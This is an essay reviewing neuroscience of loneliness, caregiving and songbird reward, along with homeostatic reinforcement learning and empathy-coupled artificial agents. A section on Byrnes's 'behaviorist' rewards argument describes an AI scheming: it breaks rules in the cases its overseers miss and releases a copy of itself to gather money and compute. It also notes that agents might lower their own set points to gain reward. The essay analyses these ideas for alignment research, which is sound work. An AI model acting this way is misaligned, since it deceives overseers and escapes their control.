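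Running through the soft tunnel quieted more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about 35% of the reunion neurons. The mouse's detector for company is apparently crude enough for fake fur to partly trigger it. This does little harm in the wild, where mice rarely come across fur with no animal inside. The designer of an artificial agent with a similar detector would have to expect the agent to find ways to trigger it without real company.

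Touch may matter less in other mice, since C57 mice didn't prefer the cloth tunnel even after longer isolation. Mice that had lacked certain touch neurons all their lives rebounded less than normal mice after isolation. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, which implies that they should have felt alone all the time. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to these mice being less sensitive to their social surroundings, so being alone creates less of a need. The amount of company a mouse needs might also adjust to what it is used to.

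### The circuit as a rule

Put together, the findings come close to the kind of pseudocode that Byrnes wants:

```
WHILE there is no gentle touch from companions:
    isolation neurons fire
    being alone feels bad
    need rises, up to a ceiling after about five days
WHEN a companion returns:
    touch activates reunion neurons, isolation neurons go quiet
    contact is rewarding
    seek contact in proportion to need
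    need falls, and is gone within about an hour
```

It has the same form as Byrnes's rule for hunger, and it names cell types. But some of its terms rest on much better evidence than others:

| Term | What Liu and colleagues established | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Soft touch quiets isolation neurons and lowers the need | What else counts as company, especially in strains like C57 |
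| Need | It grows for days, along with activity in isolation neurons | Where the brain stores it |
| Bad feeling | Mice avoid stimulation of isolation neurons and of their fibers to the habenula | How bad it is compared with hunger or pain |
| Reward | Dopamine rises at reunion after three days alone | Whether it rises more after longer isolation |
| Enough company | Activating reunion neurons weakens the rebound | What level of company the mouse is aiming for |

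The biggest gap is how the brain stores the need for social contact. Stimulating isolation neurons with light for a few minutes strengthened a rebound that came after the light was off, so the brain must store the need somehow. In the 2023 version of the study, Liu and colleagues listed three possibilities: the isolation neurons' own firing could change over days, a signaling chemical could build up, or synapses could change in strength. Recording the same neurons for days could help tell these apart.

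To turn the rule into an equation, a programmer would also need numbers for how fast the need grows and what level of company is enough. Cressy, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis*, divide the problem into a detector that measures company, a control center that compares it with a set point, and an effector that corrects the difference. They propose that the set point can shift when the animal can't correct a long shortage, and that experience changes how far company can stray from the set point before the animal reacts. If so, the program would need to specify both the settings at birth and how they change.

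Cressy and colleagues' candidates for the control center include the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. These regions belong to the Learning Subsystem, so if they are right, part of the comparison might be learned. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the hypothalamus does at least part of the comparison. Cressy and colleagues also expect animals to withdraw when they have too much company, which the reunion experiments didn't test.

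Brain regions outside the preoptic area are involved too. *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* describes dopamine neurons in the brainstem that, when stimulated, also make mice seek company and avoid the place where the stimulation happens. It also cites a human study in which ten hours of isolation heightened the midbrain's response to social cues, so people may have a similar drive. But a phone call can relieve human loneliness without any touch, and people can be lonely on a packed train. The human drive must therefore respond to learned concepts as well, which raises the symbol grounding problem that the mouse circuit largely avoids by using touch.

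### Parenting, mating and competing drives

Other social drives also involve pairs of cell groups with opposite effects. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, describe two such groups that control how mice treat pups. One group, in the preoptic area, promotes care, and the other, in the nearby bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, promotes attacks. Each inhibits the other, and the animal's reproductive state shifts the balance between them.

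This is nearly the wiring that Byrnes proposes for friend and enemy. It isn't the circuit he is looking for, because it governs responses to pups and one of the groups lies outside the hypothalamus. But it shows that mammals use mutual inhibition to choose between kindness and violence toward another animal, which makes his proposal more plausible.

Parenting is also strongly rewarding. Female rats press levers to get access to pups, sometimes more often than for cocaine. Yet the cells don't divide neatly by drive. The preoptic neurons that promote care belong to a population that also contributes to mating and to torpor, a state of slowed metabolism. Hormones change what some of the cells do. In *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, Logeman, Horvath and colleagues (2025) found one group of neurons that is active only in nursing mothers. They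 also found that male hormones alter another group, which is involved in parenting in both sexes, in a way that promotes attacks on pups.

The lateral hypothalamus, which helps animals choose between drives, is even harder to divide by function. *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) argues that overlapping groups of its cells take part in several behaviors, which challenges the idea that each behavior has a separate module. For example, one population with leptin receptors reduces eating and promotes social contact when a mouse is moderately hungry, but it doesn't reduce eating when the mouse is very hungry.

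Chen, Altafi and colleagues (2024), in *The dynamic state of a prefrontal–hypothalamic–midbrain circuit commands behavioral transitions*, recorded 2,417 neurons in this region while mice chose between eating, meeting another mouse and exploring an object. They could predict a mouse's next behavior with about 85% accuracy from activity in the two seconds before it switched. When they disrupted the timing of that activity, the mice stopped switching. A list of drives would therefore be incomplete without a rule for settling conflicts between them, and the brain may settle some of these conflicts without using reward.

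### Wanting company and caring how others feel

A lonely mouse only needs to know that another mouse is present, not how that mouse is doing. An AI with only this drive would want people around but have no reason to care whether they were happy. Compassion is harder to study in animals because the need for company can look like kindness. For example, a rat that frees a trapped companion may just want someone to play with.

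*Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the two motives. A free rat could open the door of a narrow tube to release a trapped rat, which then escaped into a separate part of the arena, behind a perforated divider. Each free rat had 12 daily sessions. Five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight rats with an empty tube learned to open it. In a second experiment, 31 of 56 rats became regular helpers, again with no significant difference between cagemates and strangers.

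These results weaken one of the findings that seemed to support Byrnes's friend/enemy parameter. In the older version of the test, where the rats end up together, adult rats rarely free strangers of another strain. If they do free strangers when a divider keeps the two rats apart afterwards, their reluctance in the older test may have come from not wanting to share a space with a stranger, rather than from indifference to its distress.

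Ruzal and colleagues also silenced the nucleus accumbens in the older version of the test. Rats that had this region silenced while learning the task still learned to free a trapped rat, but they spent less time sniffing and following the freed rat. Helping and wanting contact therefore seem to depend on partly different circuits. However, the team hasn't found cells whose silencing stops the helping, and a rat might open the door mainly to end a distressing scene. The divider could strengthen that motive by letting the rat keep some distance from the other animal.

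Researchers are closer to identifying a circuit for comforting. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experimenters injected a mouse in the back of the neck with a painful ingredient of bee venom. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the injured spot, mostly in the first 15 minutes. Numbing the injection site reduced this care. When the experimenters then brought in a second mouse in pain, the caregiver gave it about as much attention as it had given the first, so exhaustion didn't explain why the earlier care had tapered off.

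Mice kept behind a divider from a cagemate in pain had higher levels of a stress hormone than mice that could reach the cagemate, and an anti-stress drug reduced how much mice cared for a cagemate in pain. Geng and colleagues conclude that the caregiver shares the other mouse's stress, and that caring for it relieves both animals. They traced the behavior to vasopressin neurons in the hypothalamus, which activate cells in the central amygdala. Those cells send fibers to the ventral tegmental area. Destroying either the vasopressin neurons or the amygdala cells reduced the caregiving. Activating the amygdala cells made mice groom even healthy cagemates, and make licking motions when no other mouse was there.

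This resembles Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, but the reward might come from the licking itself. Mice preferred a chamber where the experimenters stimulated the fibers running from the amygdala cells to the ventral tegmental area, and the same stimulation lowered their stress even when a divider kept them from helping anyone. Any reward from artificial stimulation would occur without its usual cause, so these results don't settle what motivates the mice when they act on their own.

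The same doubt applies to other rescues. Mice tug at the tongue of an anesthetized cagemate, which wakes it sooner, according to *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, examines a similar study and cautions against assuming that the mouse means to revive its companion. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* that critics of such studies suggest the helper may be trying to avoid alarm or prepare for a threat.

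Experimenters could at least look for an answer in Geng and colleagues' circuit by recording the vasopressin neurons while a cagemate's pain fades at a distance, with no grooming or licking. If the neurons' activity tracks the pain, they could then remove the accompanying smells and sounds one at a time to learn whether the observing mouse is reacting to a simple cue or to something it has learned about how the other mouse feels.

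## Turning a drive into an equation

A learning agent trains on numbers, but the rule for loneliness in mice doesn't specify how much need rises or how rewarding contact is. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory Keramati and Gutkin proposed in 2011, supplies these amounts. It builds on an older idea in psychology that animals act to reduce their needs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review the theory and suggest extending it to social life.

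### Reward as a shrinking gap

Suppose a mouse's set point, the amount of company it is aiming for, is 1. The drive, D, measures how far the mouse is from that point, and reward is the amount by which D falls:

```
gap = set point - current level
D   = gap * gap
r   = β * (D before - D after)
```

The constant β sets how much this drive counts compared with others. Longer isolation makes reunion more rewarding. A mouse that has been alone for days might have a gap of 0.8. If a reunion narrows it to 0.3, the reward is β(0.64 − 0.09), or 0.55β. A mouse that has been alone only briefly might go from 0.4 to 0.3, which gives β(0.16 − 0.09), or 0.07β.

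The first mouse earns more reward partly because it gets more company. But the same amount of company also earns more when the gap is larger. Reducing the gap from 0.8 to 0.7 gives 0.15β, about twice as much as reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3, because the gap is squared. If D used the gap without squaring it, both steps would give 0.1β. The choice of exponent is therefore a claim about the brain, and nobody has tested it for company.

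The formula also gives negative rewards when the gap widens, and when an animal overshoots its set point, for example by eating when it is already full. Without a penalty for becoming lonely, an agent rewarded for company whenever it was lonely could accumulate reward by repeatedly isolating itself and coming back. Under the homeostatic formula, the penalty for leaving is as large as the reward for returning. Because the penalty comes first and learning agents usually discount later rewards, the round trip results in a small net loss.

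Yoshida and colleagues state this as a general result. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With β set to 1, some algebra gives:

```
total discounted reward = D at the start - (1 - γ) * total discounted D
```

The agent can't change where it starts, so it gets the most reward by keeping D as low as possible over time. This result requires discounting, because if γ were exactly 1, the last term would vanish and every route back to the set point would earn the same reward, however long it took.

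For several needs at once, the theory raises each gap to a power m, adds them up and takes the nth root. With m = 4 and n = 2, a single need gives the squared gap used above. But if the mouse whose company gap goes from 0.4 to 0.3 also has a food gap of 0.8, its reward for the same company drops from 0.07β to about 0.013β. Yoshida and colleagues report that animals show this kind of competition between needs.

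The theory also has to explain why food is rewarding on the tongue, long before the body absorbs it. A later version treats taste as a prediction of what the food will do for the body. This prediction can be innate, learned or both. Soft touch could similarly predict company, in which case fake fur would be like an artificial sweetener. But digestion eventually shows whether the prediction from taste was right, and nobody has found a later signal that would show a mouse that the soft touch came from a cloth tunnel rather than a companion.

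### Where social drives fit badly

Yoshida and colleagues discuss social drives briefly and partly speculatively. They cite the circuit Liu and colleagues described as evidence that the hypothalamus signals social needs to dopamine neurons much as it signals bodily needs. They also cite a study in which dopamine neurons signaled errors in predicting social contact, and mention a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points.

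Hunger affects social behavior and even parenting through shared circuits, which they single out as a challenge. In one study, animals short of energy were less likely to help others. They suspect the theory can handle this as competition between drives, and the calculation above at least goes in the right direction. A second difficulty is exploration. A thirsty agent that has found water should stay and drink, but it may also need to look for food. Standard methods for balancing staying and exploring assume rewards don't change with the agent's needs.

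Compassion is harder to fit into the formula than loneliness, because a friend's happiness isn't something the body runs short of. Byrnes's circuit has no set point, so it would keep producing reward as long as the friend stayed happy and the reflex kept firing. A programmer could add a set point for the friend's well-being, and researchers have tried something close to this in artificial agents, but that would be a different hypothesis from Byrnes's.

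Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object to turning drives into a single number. Exceeding some bodily limits is lethal, so they think a drive often works as a constraint to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximize. Suppose foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, hiding brings neither, and an animal can accept an average risk of at most 1%. Its best plan is to forage half the time. Now suppose the animal instead maximizes a single reward, equal to food minus a penalty for each percentage point of risk. If the penalty is below 5, it should always forage, and if the penalty is above 5, it should always hide. At exactly 5 it has no preference, so no penalty makes foraging half the time the uniquely best plan.

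Real animals get hungrier while they hide, so a reward that depends on hunger could still make them alternate. Hamidi and Deacon accept that a single number can handle weights that change with circumstances. Their objection is stronger for a designer who wants an agent to respect a hard limit. They also point out that homeostatic theories leave the origin of set points to evolution, so a programmer would have to measure or guess them.

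### Set points that move

Allostasis is regulation that adjusts to expected conditions, in some models by moving the set point. *Social* allostasis adds the effects of other individuals. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulated six simple creatures on a grid, each with a need for energy (set point 0.7) and a need for company (set point 0.8). At each step, a creature weighted its needs by what it could see and acted on the larger one, either eating food or touching another creature.

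Khan compared three versions:

- In the homeostatic version, both set points stayed fixed.
- In the allostatic version, a signal modeled on the stress hormone cortisol rose when needs went unmet or resources were scarce. As it rose, the set point for energy fell.
- The social version added a signal modeled on oxytocin, which rose with grooming. It made creatures harder to stress and less sensitive to differences in rank. Stressed creatures sometimes attacked others instead of grooming them.

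Khan ran each version 24 times in three worlds, with steady, gradually changing or abruptly changing food. Compared with homeostatic creatures, allostatic creatures lived 13% longer on average, and social allostatic creatures lived 29% longer. The advantage grew as the food supply became less stable.

Survival is the fairest of Khan's measures. Khan also reports that the social creatures stayed closer to their set points, but a creature that lowers its target for energy gets closer to the target without eating anything. One of the reported numbers doesn't fit the published equations either. The average stress threshold in the harshest world was 0.45, while the equation for it can't produce a value below 0.5. (Perhaps the average counted dead creatures as zero.)

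The simulation shows less about loneliness than its title suggests, because the set point for company stayed at 0.8 throughout and the creatures followed fixed rules instead of learning from reward. Khan also gave adaptation no harmful effects, though in real bodies it causes wear and tear.

If the set point for company can shift, as Cressy and colleagues propose, the formula would reward an agent for wanting less company. When the set point of an agent with no company drops from 0.8 to 0.5, D falls from 0.64 to 0.25 and the agent receives a reward of 0.39β. An agent that could influence its own set point might learn to lower it on purpose. The designer can prevent this by using the same set point to calculate both values of D, but nobody knows whether brains do.

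Anticipation alone doesn't show that a set point has moved. In an earlier simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an animal learned to shiver when it heard a bell that came before a chill. Its target temperature never changed. It warmed up in advance because this kept its total deviation from the target low.

### How a songbird grades its own singing

A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult tutor's song, usually by the age of 35 days, then practices until his own song settles at about 90 days. Nobody feeds him for singing well, so his brain has to produce the reward itself. The standard it uses can't be in his genes, because they don't specify which song he will hear.

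*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, 2016) tested this by making adult birds hear mistakes they hadn't made. A computer sometimes played a distorting sound over a chosen syllable as the bird sang it. Dopamine neurons that project to Area X, a part of the basal ganglia specialized for song, became less active after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was left undistorted, they became more active at the moment the distortion would have come.

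The second result suggests that the neurons compare the song with a prediction as well as with an ideal. Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes a more precise test, in which the team distorted one syllable 50% of the time and another 20%. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one scores 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second. A clean first syllable is then a surprise of +0.5, and a clean second syllable only +0.2. The neurons did respond more strongly to the clean first syllable.

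Those birds were adults hearing artificial errors, but Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X while six young males learned to sing. They scored each attempt at a syllable by how close it came to the bird's eventual adult version, relative to his previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of attempts for 24 of 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. Over hundreds of later attempts, syllables shifted toward the variants that had come with more dopamine.

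Kasdin and colleagues measured distance from the bird's *own* later song, although writers often describe this signal as the distance from the tutor's song, as Asterisk does. The main measurements therefore don't establish that the tutor's song is the standard. If dopamine had rewarded arbitrary variants, the song would have drifted toward them, and they would have looked "closer to adult" in hindsight. But the tutor's song probably is the standard, because when a bird was adding an element of his tutor's syllable, the attempts that included it came with more dopamine.

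The reward also depends on who is present. Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, repeated the distortion experiment with a female present. The difference in dopamine between clean and distorted syllables fell by about half, from a score of 7.4 to 3.4. Dopamine in Area X now rose when the female called during the male's song. Her calls had much less effect when he was silent, and recorded calls played at various points in the courtship didn't reliably raise dopamine.

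Courtship also competed with thirst. When thirsty males were alone and quiet, they fetched water after 78% of the signals that it was available. They did so least often when they were singing to a female, and their dopamine response to the signal shrank too. A formula for the finch's reward would therefore need terms for song quality, the female's calls and water, with weights that depend on who is there. In homeostatic theory, the weights depend on unmet needs, but here the chance to court changes them within moments.

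### Rewards for what an agent is thinking

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he says that almost every reward function in the AI literature is behaviorist. Examples include a game score and a model trained on human judgments to grade a chatbot's answers, since its only input is the text. Curiosity is an exception because it rewards an agent for being surprised, and surprise depends on what the agent expected.

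The finch's reward is internal but still nearly behaviorist, because a person with a microphone and a recording of the tutor could compute roughly the same score without knowing anything about the bird's thoughts. In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone uses the finch to support Byrnes's theory. The example shows that a brain can base a reward on something it has learned, but not that a brain rewards thoughts about what others feel.

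Byrnes thinks human social instincts rely on short-term predictors that respond to what a person believes, whether or not anything outside has changed. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines a supernatural being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button. The button will destroy a planet of happy aliens so far away that nobody will ever know. He wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens would feel bad as immediately as stubbing a toe does.

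The aliens may not have faces or voices, so they wouldn't trigger any of his inborn detectors. But his predictor would still respond to the thought of them. Byrnes thinks this concern persists because the predictor learns only when real people are present.

His case against behaviorist rewards begins with rules that an AI can sometimes break unnoticed. Suppose breaking a rule is worth +1 to the AI, getting caught brings a penalty of 20, and its overseers catch 95% of violations. An AI that can't tell when they are watching expects to lose 18 by breaking the rule, so it obeys. If it can recognize the 5% of cases they would miss, it gains 1 each time it breaks the rule in one of them. Better monitoring makes these cases rarer, but training still rewards the AI for finding them.

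Byrnes expects the result to be scheming, or acting cooperative while looking for a chance to do something terrible. An AI that cared only about its reward would have a reason to release a copy of itself outside the lab, because the copy could gather money and computing power for almost any goal. He admits that this argument isn't airtight, because even if escape would be a good strategy, training doesn't always find the best one.

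He answers several objections:

- Developers could set traps and punish the AI for falling into them. Byrnes replies that a prisoner punished for failed escapes doesn't stop wanting to leave, but gets better at judging which chances are real.
- "Follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so training might favor it. He replies that game-playing programs easily learn exceptions, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue.
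- Chatbots trained on human ratings don't plot coups. He replies that, as of 2025, most of their ability came from imitating text rather than from reinforcement learning. He was more worried about models trained on tasks with automatically checked answers, which had already lied and cheated.

The second reply is the most convincing because it relies only on an ability that AI systems already have. The prisoner analogy is weaker because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas the objection is about training that shapes what the AI wants in the first place.

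A reward that depends on thoughts isn't automatically safe either. Byrnes says curiosity makes alignment harder, and he acknowledges that the post doesn't explain in detail how non-behaviorist rewards would escape his argument. People get around Sympathy Reward by not thinking about those who suffer. An AI with a similar reward might learn to think about its victims in terms its predictors don't recognize.

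### Many rewards, one behavior

Suppose a neighbor fixes Ana's bicycle every week while she watches. The work costs him 1 unit of effort, and he gets a reward of 3 for something about the result. Here are three things it could be:

| What earns the 3 units | When Ana watches | When Ana will never know who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is happy | He helps | He helps |
| Ana is pleased with him | He helps | He doesn't help |
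| He imagines Ana being pleased with him | He helps | He helps |

Someone who has only seen him work in front of Ana can't tell which reward he has. Seeing him help in secret would rule out the second possibility but leave the other two. A new test could separate those, perhaps whether he would do something that makes Ana happier but that she disapproves of. But an observer could then propose a fourth reward that fits all the results. This is called the identification problem. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, so we can't tell from behavior alone which one the brain uses.

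Even behavior that looks irrational rules out few reward functions. *Reward Function Design* retells the story of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap it back, over and over. The swaps waste money if he cares about pizza, but they are cheap entertainment if he enjoys making the waiter run.

Homeostatic reward has its own version of the problem. A brain could reward a fall in D, or it could impose a penalty equal to D at every step. Yoshida and colleagues' result implies that both rules lead to the same best behavior. Yet at the reunion that narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.3, the first rule gives +0.55 and the second gives −0.09. If company were the only need, changing β wouldn't affect the best behavior either, so researchers can learn the size of β only by making animals choose between company and something else, such as food.

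Dopamine recordings might not separate the two rules. Dopamine neurons seem to signal prediction errors rather than raw reward, and once an animal has learned what to expect, the two rules produce the same prediction errors, apart from a constant factor. Experimenters would have to record the inputs to the dopamine neurons, or measure dopamine before the animal has learned what to expect, to tell the rules apart.

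Circuit data has already settled some questions of this kind. A lonely mouse might seek company because being alone feels bad or because company feels good, and Liu and colleagues' place tests found evidence for both explanations. In finches, Kasdin and colleagues tested whether the dopamine response to an attempt at a syllable depended only on that attempt or also on earlier ones. The response was smaller when earlier attempts had been better, as it should be if dopamine signals a prediction error.

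In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier step, how a finch's brain might detect a wrong note. They propose that a young bird's auditory circuit learns to cancel the tutor's song as he listens. When he later sings, the circuit cancels the correct notes, and the remaining activity is the error. They simulated four circuits that could learn to do this, each with a different arrangement of cells or changeable connections. All four developed an error signal, so a bird's song alone might not reveal which circuit he has.

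The team then compared the simulations with recordings from adult finches, made before and after deafening, with noise played over half of the target syllables. Only the circuit that learned through its inhibitory neurons reliably reproduced the pattern of responses, including when its timing signals were sparse or irregular. Its error signal was also good enough to train a simple artificial agent to copy a finch's song. The team simulated only four circuits, and another might fit the recordings equally well.

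The equivalent experiment for the neighbor who fixes Ana's bicycle would be to find the cells that deliver his reward and see what activates them when he works unobserved. If they respond to Ana's happiness but not to his thoughts about her opinion of him, the first row of the table is right. Nobody can do this in people at the level of single cell types, and it is unclear whether mice care about one another's opinions.

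## Tests in artificial agents

A programmer writes an artificial agent's reward, so researchers don't have to infer it from the agent's behavior. They can train an agent on a proposed drive and see how it behaves. Yoshida and Man (2025) did this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using the homeostatic formula and a second agent in need.

Yoshida and Man started from an experiment with capuchin monkeys. When a mesh separated two monkeys and only one could reach the food, that monkey shared it. They wanted to know what an agent that only looks after its own body would need to share food too.

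### Three worlds and four kinds of agent

In the simplest world, an agent called the Possessor has an endless supply of food and can either eat or pass. The other agent, the Partner, gets hungry but cannot act. At each step, a fed agent has a 10% chance of going hungry and, once hungry, stays that way until it gets food. The episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

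The second world is a corridor with five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner trapped at the left. Energy is now a number with a set point of 0. Each step uses 0.003 and a meal adds 0.1, so each agent needs a meal about every 33 steps to keep its energy steady. A delivery takes ten steps, including the walk back. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so overfeeding can end it too.

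In the third world, both agents roam an open field and can find, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that puts it in this state. Energy falls by 0.001 per step, so an immobile agent's partner has about 300 steps to bring it food.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

| Condition | Agent sees its partner's energy | Partner's drive counts toward the agent's own |
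|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the agent's total drive was its own drive plus its partner's drive multiplied by a coupling weight, w, set to 0.5. Each condition had 20 agents or pairs, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In all three worlds, only the coupled agents learned to help. Seeing the partner's energy without coupling did not lead to helping, and those episodes stayed short. Among coupled agents, seeing the partner's energy made helping more selective. In the simplest world, a coupled Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while one that could see it passed food mostly when the Partner was hungry. In the field, a coupled agent fetched food for a partner that had run out of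 energy and got it moving again.

The field experiment did not test the hard case of a selfish partner, which might have lived off the other agent's deliveries. Both agents trained a single shared network, so each only ever met a partner exactly as helpful as itself.

### The food-sharing game by hand

The simplest world is small enough to check without a computer. Yoshida and Man define the drive as the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is, with 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. Suppose the Possessor is fed, the Partner is hungry, and the scaling constant β is 1:

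```
drive when fed    = -ln(0.95) ≈ 0.05
drive when hungry = -ln(0.05) ≈ 3.00
difference                    ≈ 2.94

gain from passing = w * 2.94
cost of passing   = 0.1 * 2.94 ≈ 0.29
```

The loss comes from the 10% chance that the Possessor goes hungry because it didn't eat. In this one-step calculation, helping gains more than it loses once w exceeds 0.1. At w = 0.5, helping gains 1.47 and loses 0.29, so the agent should help. If both are hungry, eating yields 2.94 and passing yields 1.47, so the Possessor feeds itself first. Over many steps the threshold should be lower than 0.1, because a Possessor that goes hungry can eat at the next step, while a Partner that gets nothing stays hungry.

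With w at zero, the Possessor loses by passing and gains nothing, no matter how well it sees. Yoshida and Man point this out before they run the simulation. The threat of the episode ending doesn't give the Possessor a reason to pass either. If it eats at every step, its drive stays at 0.05, and since reward is the fall in drive, it has no further reward to lose when the episode ends.

The failure of cognitive empathy is therefore more a consequence of the reward function than a discovery about empathy. So is the success of affective empathy, because a coupled agent's reward is its own reward plus half of what the Partner would get from the same formula. In an earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) describe the coupling as a hypothetical term that they introduced into the reward function. The training results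 are evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the helpful behavior, even when it takes a long sequence of moves. The experiment doesn't explain how a brain, or an AGI, would come to have the coupling term.

### Reading a partner's expression

The coupled agents could read their partner's energy directly, which no animal can do. In another experiment, each agent displayed an expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed, randomly chosen network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network, much as members of one species smile in the same way.

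The Possessor knew its own energy and its own expression, so it could train a decoder to work backward from the expression to the energy. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression and used the estimate in its drive. The numbers below are how many steps both agents survived in the corridor:

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, given the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
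| Cognitive, given the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, given the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, given the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last 333 steps, so the cognitive agents kept the Partner alive about as long as agents that ignored it would have. The coupled agents kept it alive several times longer.

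In the right-hand column, coupled agents with an untrained decoder kept the Partner alive for over 1,000 steps on average, even though such a decoder produces meaningless estimates. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and call for more experiments. One possible reason is that even a random decoder's output depends on the Partner's energy, so in some runs feeding the Partner may have happened to push that output in the rewarded direction. If so, an agent can look considerate while entirely misreading the other agent, and an observer who only counts deliveries wouldn't notice.

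The trained decoder resembles the readout in Byrnes's circuit, in which a predictor that learned to recognize your own pleasure responds to Zoe's smile. In both cases, the learning uses only one's own states, and nothing corrects the estimate when it is about someone else. But Yoshida and Man themselves connected the Partner's expression to the decoder and the decoder to the reward, so their agent never had to work out that another agent existed or which of its inputs concerned that agent. The experiment therefore doesn't test the part of the problem that Byrnes's detectors, reflex and gate are meant to solve.

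### A version that researchers can take apart

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, made the same comparison in an agent that doesn't learn. Its planner simulates the possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted effect on the agent's own internal state. The partner's distress affects that state with strength λ, which plays the same role as w.

In a one-step game, the agent has an energy of 0.55, its partner has 0.20, and there is one piece of food. The agent switches from eating to passing when the coupling λ reaches about 0.91, roughly nine times the threshold in Yoshida and Man's game. Much of the gap is probably due to how much the agent loses by helping. It gives up the only meal and ends at 0.54 instead of 0.79, whereas passing food in Yoshida and Man's game meant a 10% risk of hunger. A coupling tuned in one world could easily be too weak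 in another.

Sanyal's second task is a corridor where the agent has to fetch the food, carry it past a hazard and hand it over. A coupled agent does this by the ninth of 18 steps. Its partner ends with an energy of 0.27 instead of 0.02, and its own energy drops from 0.745 to 0.605. Sanyal then disabled the coupling in some agents and gave others an incorrect signal of the partner's energy. Both changes stopped the agents from helping, while a sham change had no effect. Neuroscientists silence cells in mice for the same purpose, but Sanyal could be certain that nothing else had changed.

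When Sanyal raised the cost of living in the corridor, helping disappeared at every strength tested, up to λ = 1. With low costs it had appeared at 0.25. (The simulation contains no randomness, so the 64 reruns of each condition all came out the same and count as one observation.)

Sanyal argues that this coupling isn't just a relabeled social reward, because the planner's score has no separate term for the partner's welfare. The partner's distress first changes the agent's internal state, which the planner then scores. But this difference is smaller than it sounds, because one of the four quantities in the score is the coupled distress, so a fixed share of the partner's distress counts against every plan. Like Yoshida and Man, Sanyal built in concern for the partner by hand, though one step earlier.

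### Earlier social rewards

Researchers had been writing social terms into rewards for years. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave agents an aversion to inequality. Each agent lost some reward when others earned more than it did, which resembles envy, and some when others earned less, which resembles guilt. The agents played games in which everyone does better if everyone shows restraint, such as harvesting apples that grow back only if enough remain on the trees. Guilt made agents contribute more to shared work, and envy made them punish those who took too much.

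In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing one another. Their program estimated how differently a second agent would have acted if the first had done something else, and gave the first agent a larger reward for a larger difference. This also improved cooperation, and Yoshida and Man suggest adding a similar reward to their own agents. But agents can also influence each other through threats, so whether such a reward produces helpful agents depends on what kinds of influence the game allows.

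Both rewards use other agents' payoffs and actions, which the program already has. Neither depends on what an agent believes another agent feels.

### aintelope and its benchmarks

In June 2022, three people from the effective altruism community in Hamburg began a project to test Byrnes's program directly, which they announced that summer in *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"*. By then they had built a toy world and a simple agent based on Byrnes's framework, and had collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They hoped to show that a few instincts can shape complex behavior, to see whether instincts speed up learning, and then to study groups of agents. Ideally, the agents would end up acting as if they valued altruism or honesty.

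The team's next planned steps were short-term predictors for food and social cues that lead to collaboration. Progress was slow because the members had jobs and families and worked as volunteers until September 2023, when a grant began to pay for two of them. *aintelope project update* (2024) reports that the team held hackathons, ran experiments on learning speed and alignment, and worked on agents with several instincts, but it gives no experimental results.

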